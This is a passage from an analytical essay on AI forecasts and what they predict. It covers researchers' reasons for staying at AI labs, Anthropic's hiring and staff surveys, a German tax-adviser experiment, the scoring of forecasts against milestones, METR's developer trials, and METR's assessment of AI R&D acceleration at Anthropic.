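Expected benefits are a different defence. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, writes that good outcomes are the most likely but that the chance of catastrophe is high enough to take seriously. A person who expects AI to cure most diseases may accept a risk that horrifies someone else, especially if she thinks mainly of people alive today, who would otherwise die of those diseases. Critics may find this reckless, but their disagreement with her is about values, not whether she believes her forecast. However, the benefits alone don't justify hurrying, because if ten more years of work would greatly reduce the risk, most of the benefits would still be there afterwards.

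Finally, some researchers may think they ought to leave but stay because they have mortgages, visas, friends at work and shares that will soon vest. Mills contrasts Coxon with earlier safety researchers who resigned after years of work, presumably once their shares had vested. Pay can also make the other arguments for staying seem more persuasive than they are. A researcher who earns a great deal by staying has a strong motive to believe that she is replaceable, that she has influence, or that she is helping to stay ahead of someone worse.

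All of these explanations predict that a worried person goes to work, but their other predictions differ.

| Why she stays | What she would probably do |
|---|---|
| She doesn't believe in the risk | Give much lower figures in a private survey, or refuse even small bets that fit her forecast |
| She believes rivals would continue without her company | Support a binding slowdown that covers every company |
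| She thinks the benefits outweigh the risk | Oppose that slowdown, even if everyone would comply |
| She thinks she is replaceable | Leave if her skills become rare and important to the project |
| She hopes for influence | Raise objections, seek safety work, and leave if her objections keep failing |
| Pay or inertia holds her back | Leave soon after her shares become hers, or when her circumstances change |

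The question about a binding slowdown may be the most useful, because it separates people who feel trapped in a race from those who want to race. The July letter comes close, but it is a request to prepare tools, which people in both groups could sign. AI Impacts' question about the best rate of progress comes closer, since its premise is that every project changes speed together. A private survey of company staff that paired it with a question about the chance of catastrophe would show how many of those who see a serious risk would still choose the present speed.

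Testing other predictions requires records. A researcher could use public profiles and publications to track which of the 867 people who had given their names by the first evening change employer or move into safety work over the next few years. She could then compare them with colleagues who had similar jobs and didn't sign. To study the effect of pay, she would also need to know when each person's shares vested, which usually only the company and the employee know.

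## What AI companies do about the future their staff and leaders expect

Even if everyone at an AI company gave the same forecast, an outsider couldn't work out from it what the company would do. An employee who changes her mind about AI can resign the same day, but a company's decisions depend on leaders, who may disagree with the staff and with each other, and on rivals, investors and the law.

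Anthropic's leaders have described the future of work in different ways. In May 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that when AI does 90% of a job, the other 10% expands to fill people's time and makes them about ten times as productive. In June he said that large and lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income. Fortune (2026) contrasts this with the view of the company's chief economist, Peter McCrory, who had so far seen no significant effect of AI on the US labour market. Both men could be right, since McCrory was describing the present, but neither offers much guidance to a manager deciding how many engineers to hire next year.

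### Hiring people while expecting AI to do their work

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August 2026, over half of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030, and 95% expected the company's headcount to grow within a year. According to NDTV, these were the employees' personal views, not company plans.

Anthropic published a study of its own hiring, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), on the same day as the survey. The study used internal data and 17 interviews with employees. Since early 2025, the share of junior people among new technical hires had fallen from 27% to 9%, and their share of all technical staff from 21% to 14%.

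People who expect AI to do most of their work also expect to have more colleagues. These expectations can be consistent, partly because the headcount question covers the next year, while the question about their own work covers a point more than four years away. An engineer could expect the company to grow until 2028 and shrink afterwards. The headcount question also covers only the direction of change, so someone who expects ten extra people gives the same answer as someone who expects thousands.

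But staff numbers could keep growing until 2030 even if the forecast about their work comes true. If the amount of work a company does is multiplied by *g*, and AI takes over a share *a* of it, the number of people it needs changes by:

$$\frac{N_{\text{new}}}{N_{\text{old}}}=g(1-a)$$

If AI does 80% of the work, the company needs as many people as before when it does five times as much.

| Share of work AI does | Growth in work that keeps staff numbers the same | Equivalent growth per year over four years |
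|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 19% |
| 80% | 5 times | 50% |
| 90% | 10 times | 78% |
| 95% | 20 times | 111% |

The third row corresponds to Amodei's remark about the remaining 10%. Growth of 50% a year would be extraordinary for most employers, but Anthropic's workforce had tripled in one year. Someone who works there could reasonably expect the company to need more people in 2030 even if AI does 80% of the work.

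The formula leaves out the time people spend supervising AI. Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even for non-technical employees, reading everything their Claude agents (AI systems that work with little supervision) produce would take half the working week. Employees already spend about 22% of their time managing agents, more than double the share a year earlier, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which relays an account in the Guardian. If AI did 80% of the old work but checking it took as much time as 20% of that work, people would still have 40% as much to do as before. The company's work would then only have to grow to two and a half times its old level to keep everyone busy.

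But much of the growth may be in work that AI does almost entirely by itself. In May 2026, agents at Anthropic began to log more hours than employees did, and by August they logged six times as many. An agent's hour may achieve much more or much less than a person's, so these figures don't measure AI's share of the company's work. They do show that activity can expand very quickly without new staff.

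The staff's optimism about their employer also fits their forecast of high unemployment, because a company that sells automation can grow while its customers cut jobs.

### What happened to the junior jobs

The number of juniors at Anthropic may have risen even though their share of technical employees fell from 21% to 14%. If the technical departments tripled along with the rest of the company, every 100 technical employees would have become 300, and the number of juniors would have risen from 21 to 42. Bot Mutiny's summary says that "headcount dropped from about 21% to 14%", which a reader could easily take to mean that the company shrank.

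The number of juniors hired is less certain. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports that total technical hiring grew, but not by how much. If it tripled, Anthropic hired as many juniors as before, because 9% of 300 and 27% of 100 are both 27. If it doubled, junior hiring fell by a third. Promoting junior engineers to senior roles also lowers the junior share of existing staff, even if nobody leaves.

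So the company could be growing and hiring proportionally fewer juniors while employing people who expect AI to take over most of their work. That would not establish whether AI caused the change in hiring.

In April 2026, around a third of managers of machine-learning teams and a fifth of managers of software engineers reported that they were hiring less because of AI. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, gave a reason for preferring experienced staff in an interview quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*. He said that experienced researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments, but now that Claude does much of this, "the returns on intuition are much greater than before".

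Most managers didn't report hiring less because of AI, though, and a company might come to prefer experienced people for other reasons. As Anthropic became better known, it could probably attract senior engineers who would once have turned it down. A team growing very fast also has little time to train beginners.

Data from the wider labour market help to separate the effect of AI from these local causes. Modestino and Cheng (2026), in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, studied nearly all US online job advertisements and found that vacancies for junior software developers fell by 14–15% relative to senior ones after the release of ChatGPT. The fall was smaller in related technical occupations and absent in mechanical engineering. This pattern is consistent with AI causing the fall, though software companies also had other problems in those years.

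Anthropic's shift was several times as large as the national one. Juniors fell from 27% to 9% of its hires, so the ratio of juniors to others fell by 73%. The comparison is inexact because one figure counts hires and the other vacancies, and they cover different periods. Heavy use of agents and the company's rapid rise are both plausible reasons for the larger shift.

Outside researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the motives behind the hiring report and its framing, according to Bot Mutiny. The Guardian also reported that Anthropic could list on the stock market as early as November 2026. A report about employees who direct many AI agents is good advertising for the agents. Two of the report's four authors, including McCrory, are economists at Anthropic. Wilmers is a professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management, and Catipon works for the software company Atlassian. The figures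 come from employment records, which are harder to distort than opinions, but Anthropic owns the records and chose what to publish.

Each engineer was committing about five times as much code as six months earlier, but the report warns that more code isn't necessarily better code. Mint's *AI automation reshapes recruitment as Anthropic sees entry-level hiring drop to 9%* adds that the report credits some of the company's gains to causes other than AI. The report also concedes that protecting existing employees won't help people who are never hired. Output rose when individual employees took up new AI tools, so the company didn't simply replace its staff with more productive people. But employees might have adopted the tools just when they had the most to do.

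The junior share had been falling since early 2025, and advertisements for junior posts fell especially sharply after December 2025, but Anthropic did not ask its staff about 2030 until August 2026. Managers may have held similar expectations earlier, but they explained the change by pointing to tasks Claude had already taken over, such as writing code and finding bugs. This suggests that Anthropic changed its hiring in response to what AI could already do. The same experience may also have raised the staff's expectations for 2030. If so, the forecasts and the hiring would be closely related even if no manager acted on a forecast.

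Comparing teams within the company would give better evidence. If managers who expected faster progress in 2025 later hired fewer juniors than colleagues whose teams used Claude just as much, their expectations probably influenced their hiring. Anthropic has the records to check this, provided it also asked managers for forecasts at the time.

### Changing employers' beliefs on purpose

An experiment can avoid this problem by changing what employers believe and observing what they do next. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) did this with German tax advisers in *Beliefs about Bots*. Between November 2024 and April 2025, they emailed everyone on the official register, using more than 80,000 addresses, and received 1,736 usable responses. Most came from small firms, with a median of nine employees.

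For each of four tax occupations, respondents estimated what share of the main tasks a computer could already do. A random three-quarters of them then saw an animation that placed some or all of their estimates next to those of a research institute run by the Federal Employment Agency. The rest saw only their own estimates. Everyone then gave the four estimates again on a new screen.

| Occupation | Institute's estimate | Respondents who had guessed lower | Average rise caused by seeing all four estimates |
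|---|---|---|---|
| Tax clerk | 100% | 99.3% | 13.1 points |
| Certified tax assistant | 80% | 93.9% | 12.2 points |
| Tax adviser | 62% | 97.7% | 9.1 points |
| Auditor | 57% | 89.1% | 9.3 points |

Nearly all the respondents were tax advisers themselves, and they changed their minds least about their own profession.

Brüll and colleagues say that employers underestimate automation, but the institute's figures are also open to question. They count every core task equally and are based only on whether a computer could do it. Tax clerks score 100% because software exists for virtually all of their listed tasks. Employers pointed out that clients also want personal explanations and confidentiality, and that some arrive at the end of the year with a box of unsorted receipts. Employers who think a clerk is less than 100% automatable may be considering parts of the job that the task list leaves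 out.

Respondents then described their plans for the next three years. Random assignment let the team estimate how the changes in belief caused by the information affected those plans. An average change in belief raised expected revenue growth by 1.6 percentage points, expected profit growth by 2.6 and expected wage growth by only 0.3. It also raised the proportion planning to adopt AI by 9.4 points from 71%, and the proportion planning to train their staff by about 5 points from 76%.

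Plans to hire and dismiss people didn't change measurably. The team also linked the answers to job advertisements from April to August 2025, using Germany's largest collection, and again found no clear effect. The chance that a firm advertised a post rose by 0.15 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.19 to +0.50).

This interval excludes even moderate effects, as Brüll and colleagues say, but only when effects are measured in percentage points. Only 1.3% of firms, or about 23 in a sample of this size, would ordinarily have advertised in that period. Relative to that baseline, the interval runs from a fall of about 15% to a rise of 38%. Four months is also a short time for a firm with nine employees. The control group planned to hire the equivalent of 13.6% of its workforce over three years, which is about one person at a firm that size.

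A small effect on hiring may therefore have gone unnoticed. The same people did raise their expected profits and their plans to adopt AI, so they hadn't ignored the information, though some may have given higher estimates to please the researchers. The team also offered a link about AI tools for tax work to respondents who hadn't heard of any, and the information raised the share who clicked by 2.4 percentage points, from 81%. This is observed behaviour, but clicking takes almost no effort.

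The advisers had good reasons to keep their staff. Germany had more than 3.5 vacancies for every unemployed tax clerk in 2023, so a firm that dismissed one might not find a replacement. The law requires a licensed adviser for certain filings, and the state fixes the fees for many standard services. A firm that works faster can't charge more for each tax return, but it can take on more clients, so *g* in the formula rises along with *a*. An employer who accepts that AI can do more of a clerk's work could sensibly hire as many clerks as before.

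The tax firms and Anthropic differ most in how much they already use AI. More than two-thirds of the smallest tax firms had never used generative AI. Among respondents who used it regularly, the new information reduced plans both to hire and to dismiss staff. The numbers are small and the difference between users and non-users is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that beliefs about automation start to affect hiring once a firm has firsthand experience of what AI can do.

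Businesses seem to predict their own use of AI more accurately than they used to. *AI Expectations and Outcomes* compares how much US businesses said they would use AI with how much they later did, using Census Bureau surveys from 2023 to 2026. Adoption was at first slower than businesses expected, then briefly faster, and more recently close to their predictions. If German tax advisers are similar, many of those who planned to adopt AI will have done so by now, so checking their job advertisements again would be a better test than the first check.

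### When staff answers become safety evidence

Staff answers can also matter for safety. If a model could do the work of an AI researcher, its developer might be able to improve its models much faster, with less time to notice mistakes. A company could ask its researchers whether the model has reached that point, since they know the work and use the model every day.

Survey answers depend a lot on the question. In an earlier study, Anthropic's engineers and researchers reported that they used Claude in 60% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog called both the fraction of work done by AI and the speed-up of current work "relatively useless" measures, because AI changes what work a company does.

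Suppose a researcher used to run ten experiments in a 40-hour week. With AI, she finishes the same ten in 10 hours and spends the other 30 on minor variations she would never have bothered with before. She could truthfully report that she does her old work four times as fast. But if the variations teach her very little, her research has hardly sped up. A more informative question would be how many extra colleagues she would need to make the same progress without AI.

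Asking whether a model could replace a junior researcher avoids some of this, but respondents may interpret the question differently. One may imagine the model working alone for an afternoon, and another a year in which it has to learn from its mistakes and ask for help at the right time. A follow-up interview could show which the respondent had in mind. The interviewer should question people who say no as carefully as people who say yes, because otherwise the interviews will only change answers from yes to no.

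A unanimous answer from a small group can also miss disagreement among the researchers as a whole. If none of 20 randomly chosen researchers thinks the model could replace a junior colleague, up to 14% of all the researchers could still think so, at 95% confidence. Those few might be the people to listen to for a safety decision, because someone who has spent a month trying to hand her whole job to the model knows more about its limits than 19 people who use it to fix bugs.

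Hiring records are a partial check on what managers say. An outsider might doubt managers who say that no model can replace a junior researcher but have almost stopped hiring juniors, though both could be true if a senior researcher with agents is a better use of the money than a junior one with or without them. The agents' working hours and the amount of code per engineer can be counted rather than estimated, but they measure activity more than progress. Time saved on one task doesn't all go into research. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*, reports that the staff are also spending more time in meetings.

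A staff survey is most useful to a company as a reason to test further. If even a few staff are confident that the model can do a junior researcher's work, the company should give it a junior researcher's real projects and have people who don't know who did the work judge the results. Confident answers that it can't, even many of them, are weaker evidence, because staff may have used the model only for tasks they already expected it to do well.

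### Expecting danger and agreeing to stop

Decisions to slow down are the hardest to predict from what people believe. Suppose three leaders must decide by majority vote whether to pause a project. Each will vote for a pause only if she thinks that the danger is serious and that rivals would pause too.

| Invented leader | Is the danger serious? | Would rivals pause too? | Vote on the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
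| Amara | Yes | Yes | For |
| Jonas | Yes | No | Against |
| Mei | No | Yes | Against |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Against |

A survey of these leaders would find that most consider the danger serious and that most expect rivals to follow if they pause. Each leader is sincere and consistent, but they vote two to one against a pause, which would surprise an outsider who saw only the survey results. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*, and it can arise whenever a group's decision depends on more than one belief.

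A company could commit in advance to stop under certain conditions. Unlike an expectation, a commitment limits what the company may do even if its leaders later change their minds. A promise to stop training if a model passes a named test run by outsiders leaves the company much less discretion than a promise to pause if a model becomes "too dangerous", which the company would have to interpret when a pause would be most expensive. The company may also make its promise conditional on what rivals do. This protects it from losing its lead, but two companies with the same condition could each wait for the other.

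By this standard, Anthropic and OpenAI mainly expressed an attitude when they endorsed the July 2026 employee letter, because the letter didn't specify a point at which either company would have to stop.

Outside pressure can also lead a company to act even if its staff's beliefs have not changed. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), published on 10 September, describes AI labs as "in full panic" because they worry that the public dislikes AI and despises data centres. According to Axios, the labs were already panicking before insiders at Anthropic publicly issued their latest warnings that AI could end humanity within the decade. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic two days before the article appeared.

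Public hostility and warnings from staff therefore reached the companies at almost the same time. If a company slows down in such a month, the timing alone doesn't show whether its leaders became more worried, were responding to something that had gone wrong, or wanted to calm the public. The scope of the slowdown is better evidence. A company reacting to an accident has reason to stop the system involved and similar ones, and to restart them once it has fixed the fault. Leaders who have come to fear the technology itself would also stop work that has never caused trouble, and wouldn't resume just because one fault had been fixed. A company trying to calm the public is likely to announce the pause prominently and to pause the work it can most easily spare.

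A company's decision to pause will often have several causes. An accident may convince a leader of a danger that her staff had described for years, and public anger may make it easier for her to persuade investors that a delay is worth the cost. Internal records could help separate these causes by showing whether anyone proposed the pause before the accident and who opposed it. If someone had proposed it months earlier, the accident probably affected the timing of the pause more than the belief behind it.

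## Whether expectations match what later happens

An employee can resign over a forecast that turns out to be wrong, so acting on a forecast doesn't show that it was accurate. Checking its accuracy means comparing it with what later happens. Nobody can do that yet for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but researchers have also forecast narrower tasks, from folding laundry to winning mathematics competitions, and some of the predicted dates have passed.

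### Scoring a forecast

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests, put the chance at 2.3%, and AI experts put it at 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

The usual way to grade such answers is the *Brier score*, the average squared distance between the probability and the result:

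$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast that is certain scores 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. On the olympiad question the superforecasters scored (0.023 − 1)², or 0.95, and the experts scored 0.84. Someone who answered 50% because they had no idea would have scored 0.25. If AI had failed, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005 and the experts 0.007, both nearly perfect.

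One answer isn't enough to judge a forecaster, because events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 times. A long series of answers can show whether she is *calibrated*, meaning that the things she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. But a calibrated forecaster may still be unable to tell likely events from unlikely ones. If half of all milestones arrive on time, someone who says 50% to everything is calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.25.

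The 50% dates from the AI Impacts surveys allow a similar check, since about half of the milestones should arrive before their dates if the forecasts are well calibrated. But milestones tend to arrive in groups. One advance in language models can make translation, school essays and working code possible within a year or two, so three correct forecasts may reflect only one good guess about language models.

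### Why the early arrivals come first

Suppose researchers in 2020 gave each of 20 milestones a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and one milestone then arrives each year from 2021 to 2040. The forecasts were well calibrated, because ten milestones arrive by 2030 and ten arrive later. But at the end of 2026, an observer would see only six arrivals, on average six and a half years ahead of 2030. No milestone can count as late until 2031, so she could easily conclude that researchers always underestimate the pace of AI progress.

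Readers can judge the forecasts on all milestones whose 50% date has passed, including those that still haven't arrived, rather than only on milestones that have arrived. This leaves out milestones that arrive decades early, so it helps to look at both groups.

### The AI Impacts milestones

The 2016 survey asked researchers when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks. Few of the tasks came with a definitive test of whether AI had done them, so the judgements below rest on public demonstrations, and some are open to argument. The forecast years come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* and are rounded to the nearest year.

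| Task | 50% year, as forecast in 2016 | Year reached | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best human players on new Angry Birds levels | 2019 | Not by 2019 | Humans were still beating the programs in the game's annual AI contest | Late |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019 | Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player hold'em | Slightly early; it never played the tournament |
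| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | 2022 | 2019, if at all | AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players, but not clearly level with the very best | Disputed |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Not by 2022 | A leading robot of that year folded 30 to 40 garments an hour | Late |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | About 2023 | Large language models such as GPT-4 | On time; the exact year is disputed |
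| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | 2021 | OpenAI's Codex | Early |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | 2024 | Not by 2024 | No general-purpose robot had done it | Late |
| Outperform professional testers on all Atari games | 2025 | 2020 | Agent57 passed the human benchmark on 57 games | Early; Atari made more than 57 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | 2022 or 2023 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Early |
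| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 2025 | DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 of 120 on the 2024 paper, where the top student had 90 | Very early; it sat the paper after the event |

Eight of these tasks had a 50% date of 2025 or earlier. AI achieved four of them in time and missed three, and StarCraft could be counted either way. That is close to what good forecasts would produce. However, the ten tasks are only the easier ones to judge. AI can arguably also do several others due by 2025, such as transcribing speech and answering factual questions using the internet, so across the full list, AI probably tended to progress faster than researchers expected.

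Researchers were too cautious about writing, code and mathematics, and too optimistic about robots that handle clothes and plastic bricks. The forecast for Angry Birds is hard to judge because no large company has had much reason to work on the game. The survey question was about when each task would be feasible, and a task can be feasible for years before anyone builds a system to do it.

The Putnam forecast stands out even after allowing for the fact that tasks achieved sooner than expected are the first to be observed. If researchers' beliefs followed the gamma curve of shape 2 used earlier for Ines, Tom and Ruth, a 50% date of 2050 would imply only about an 8% chance of success by late 2025. With 32 tasks on the list, one or two surprises of that size could be luck. But the olympiad result also came sooner than forecast, and those forecasts were made by a different group.

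It is too soon to say much about the 2023 list. Its respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, write a song that passes for a new one by a popular musician, and download and fine-tune a language model unaided. None of these milestones can be late before 2029. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by late 2025 Anthropic said Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and build an entire chat application similar to Slack. A website that takes payments sounds no harder, so the first milestone would have arrived two or three years early, but this inference relies on a developer's claim about a different product.

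### The 2022 tournament

The olympiad question came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in the summer of 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. They forecast dozens of short-term events and several catastrophes up to 2100, then worked in teams and tried to persuade one another.

The typical superforecaster expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the typical expert expected it in 2030. In July 2025, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42 points, the threshold for gold. The olympiad's coordinators marked Google's answers, while OpenAI had former medallists mark its answers.

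Both groups made the same kind of error on other AI questions. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and experts gave 24.6%. Participants expected faster progress than occurred in some climate technologies, such as cheap green hydrogen, so they weren't too cautious about technology in general.

In the tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The experts, who were more worried about AI, had also forecast its near-term progress more accurately. That doesn't necessarily make their view of extinction more reliable. When the institute compared individuals in 2025, those who had forecast the resolved questions more accurately held no consistent view about long-term risk.

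This may be because skill at forecasting the next three years has little to do with skill at forecasting the next eighty. Or the tournament may have been unable to detect a link, because people who disagreed enormously about 2100 often agreed about 2025. For example, if an optimist and a pessimist both give AI a 5% chance of a medal, they get the same Brier score whatever happens, so the question can't show which camp is right.

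### A panel that answers again

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel avoids one problem with the tournament by surveying the same people repeatedly. It also polls superforecasters and members of the public for comparison, and repeats some questions word for word.

The panel's eighth round, in April and May 2026, was the first to repeat a question. Participants rated how much AI will matter by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 264 experts and superforecasters had also answered nine months earlier. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Of all the participants, 74% gave an answer within one level of their earlier one, 15% raised theirs by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs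 by more than one level.

Most of the panel's questions concern dates that haven't arrived, but one about METR's *time horizon* is already partly settled. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When the survey opened, the best model's time horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours.

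A record can't go down, so unless METR revises its measurement, the public's median was already too low less than three weeks after the survey opened. The experts' median was still above the record, but not by much, with more than seven months to go. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year would mean doubling about every seven months. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had put the current doubling time for METR's horizons at 4 to 4.5 months. At that pace, the record would reach between 5 and 6.5 hours by December.

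The panel counts AI as artificial general intelligence only if it outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mostly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2039. Nobody can score that forecast for years. The panel was too cautious about time horizons, but that is only weak evidence that its 2050 forecast is also too cautious.

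### What developers thought AI did for them

People can misjudge AI's current effects as well as its future progress. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers who maintained large open-source projects and gave them 246 real tasks from their own repositories. METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer). Economists and machine-learning researchers were even further off, having predicted savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

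This trial measured tools that are now well over a year old, used by developers who already knew their code extremely well, so it doesn't prove that AI doesn't help programmers, though it gets quoted that way. Its more durable finding is that even after doing the work, the developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Anyone who asks staff how much faster AI makes them may get answers that are wrong in the same way.

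METR (2026) later repeated the experiment with newer tools. AI seemed to cut task time by 18% for developers returning from the first trial (interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for new recruits (15% less to 9% more), so neither result rules out no effect. The expected saving of 24% was badly wrong in early 2025 but close to the figure measured for returning developers about a year later.

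The second trial had a serious selection problem, because a developer who relies on AI is reluctant to join a study that bars her from using it on half her tasks. Suppose she has ten equally long tasks, and AI would cut the time by 60% on five of them and make no difference to the others. If she keeps the five that AI speeds up out of the experiment because she doesn't want to do them without AI, the trial will show no benefit, even though AI would save her 30% of her time overall. METR thinks AI from late 2025 probably sped developers up, and that the true gain could be much higher among the people and tasks its trial missed.

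METR has also resorted to asking people. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents reported a median speedup of 3 times and a gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, depending on how it asked the question. METR had expected speed to rise more than value. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

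The March 2025 figure is a reconstruction from memory and covers roughly the same period as METR's trial, in which developers slowed down. The two results cover different people, so they don't directly contradict each other, but they give little reason to accept the larger numbers as they stand.

### Forecasts by company leaders

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and essentially all of it in twelve. The 90% prediction was wrong for software in general when its deadline passed in September 2025. Sundar Pichai said in October 2025 that AI generated about half of the code even at Google, one of the heaviest users of AI.

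That autumn, Amodei replied that the forecast had already come true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. Anthropic later reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. The share could still have been 90%, but a company comfortably above 90% would probably have said so. The forecast was therefore far off on the natural reading, but on the most generous one Amodei was roughly right about his own company, though his date was somewhat early.

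Even if the forecast had been exactly right, it would have been weak evidence about productivity. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company calls that "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain. Thomas Kwa of METR still argued in July that, under standard economic assumptions, the increase implies that individual engineers sped up by more than a factor of two (listed in METR's *Notes*).

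Other prominent forecasts fell further short. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, then at Google and the University of Toronto, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still compete to hire them. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year, but Tesla only began a small service, in Austin, in 2025. These cases aren't a fair sample, because journalists remember big misses and the forecasters were selling products or arguing a case. They fit AI Impacts' finding that people who make public statements tend to name earlier dates than people who answer surveys. Both forecasts also required AI to work reliably where mistakes can kill, which takes far longer to achieve than a good demonstration.

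In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit, published a more detailed forecast, *AI 2027*. In this scenario, AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence within about three years. The scenario gives many intermediate dates, so readers can check it as events unfold. The team did this in August 2026 and judged that reality was moving about 70–90% as fast as the scenario (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

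The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the shortfall is much larger. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data that OpenAI and Google released about how their staff use AI. The length of real research tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or extended versions of METR's chart predicted. He blames the test tasks, which have to be ones a computer can mark right or wrong and so leave out the vague, messy work that fills most of a researcher's day.

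### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The AI Futures team judged its scenario slightly too fast, but three months later it concluded that AI was ahead of the scenario. It changed its mind mainly because of a report on Anthropic.

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 employees. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. The central estimate is that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

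METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmark scores into one scale. The acceleration is the slope of the line through recent models divided by the slope through earlier ones. A ratio of two means that the company made as much progress in one year as it used to make in two.

| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
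| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analyses of the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from other companies included | 1.4 times |

The first two rows are as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and the others come from Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

An estimate of acceleration depends as much on the earlier rate of progress as on the later one. If the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 20, the rate has doubled. But if those earlier years were unusually slow and the normal rate is 14, the new rate is only about 1.4 times normal. METR acknowledges that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low, and that an index of easily checked tasks may exaggerate the improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a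 la IA* (2026). Naam's objection to test tasks also applies here, because a company can double its rate of progress on well-specified problems while its models improve much less at the rest of a researcher's job.

Even if the pace of progress has doubled, AI may not be the cause. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it in late 2025, but according to Rodriguez they can't explain why it has lasted. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

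Readers can't check that figure because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, took out most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that the removed details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster. He also wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

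Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) relays the complaint that METR can't properly check Anthropic because it depends on the company's cooperation for access. METR takes no payment for this work, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models. However, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreement and uncertainty within METR's team about its verdict. METR also said that Anthropic's own public account "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

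### From a doubling to a tenfold speed-up

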